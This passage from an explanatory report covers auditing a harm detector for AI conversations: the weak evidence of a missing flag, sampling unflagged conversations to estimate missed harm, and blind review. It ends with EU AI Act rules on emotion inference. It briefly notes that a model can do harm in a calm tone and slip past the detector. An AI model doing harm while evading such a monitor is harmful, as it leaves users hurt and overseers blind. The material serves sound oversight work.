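The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a conversation is safe. In the example, the detector leaves 78.5% of harmful conversations and 95.3% of harmless ones unflagged. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.785 / 0.953, or about 0.82, which lowers the chance of harm from 0.95% to 0.78%. A flag multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

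A flag also points to a conversation that someone can read, so a reviewer can catch a false alarm. The absence of a flag prompts no such check. It could mean that nothing went wrong, the model did harm in a calm tone, the user hasn't noticed the harm yet, or the detector has stopped working. It is therefore the weakest evidence a detector provides, unless separate tests have shown that the detector's recall for the harm in question is high.

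The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 951,000 and find eight harmful ones. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.35% to 1.6%, or roughly 3,300 to 15,000 harmful conversations that the detector missed. This estimate is imprecise, but even its low end exceeds the 2,045 flagged cases, which is enough to rule out that they were most of the harm.

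A small sample can be falsely reassuring. If reviewers read only 300 unflagged conversations, they would have about a 9% chance of finding no harm. Even if they found none, the upper 95% limit on the rate of harm would be about 1%, which would allow for 9,500 missed cases.

Reviewers should read flagged and unflagged conversations in mixed order, without knowing which are which, so that the flag doesn't influence their judgment. Sampling by task outcome makes the same amount of reviewing more informative. With 500 flagged and 500 unflagged failures, reviewers would expect about 25 harmful cases in each group if the flag added no information about harm. If the true rates were 8% for flagged failures and 3% for unflagged ones, they would expect about 40 and 15, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

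### Emotion inference under EU law

Scoring users' emotions can also have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. The Act bans inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limit this ban to inferences from biometric data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, under the guidelines the ban does not cover inferences from written text.

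An employer's coding assistant could therefore check typed messages for frustration without breaking this ban, but using a webcam to detect angry faces would normally break it. Checking how someone types, rather than what they write, could also break the ban, since the law firm Freshfields lists keystroke patterns among the biometric data it covers.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is legal but high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a call centre that judges customers' anger from their voices. Under the draft, a tool that scans text or pictures for illegal or inappropriate content does not count as categorising people by biometric data. The duties for these high-risk uses begin in December 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems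 Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

Since August 2, 2026, anyone using an emotion recognition system has had to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The same biometric definition applies, so a detector that scores only users' text falls outside these rules, though data protection law still covers personal data in the messages. Scoring a model's own apparent affect also falls outside them, because the definition concerns the emotions of natural persons.
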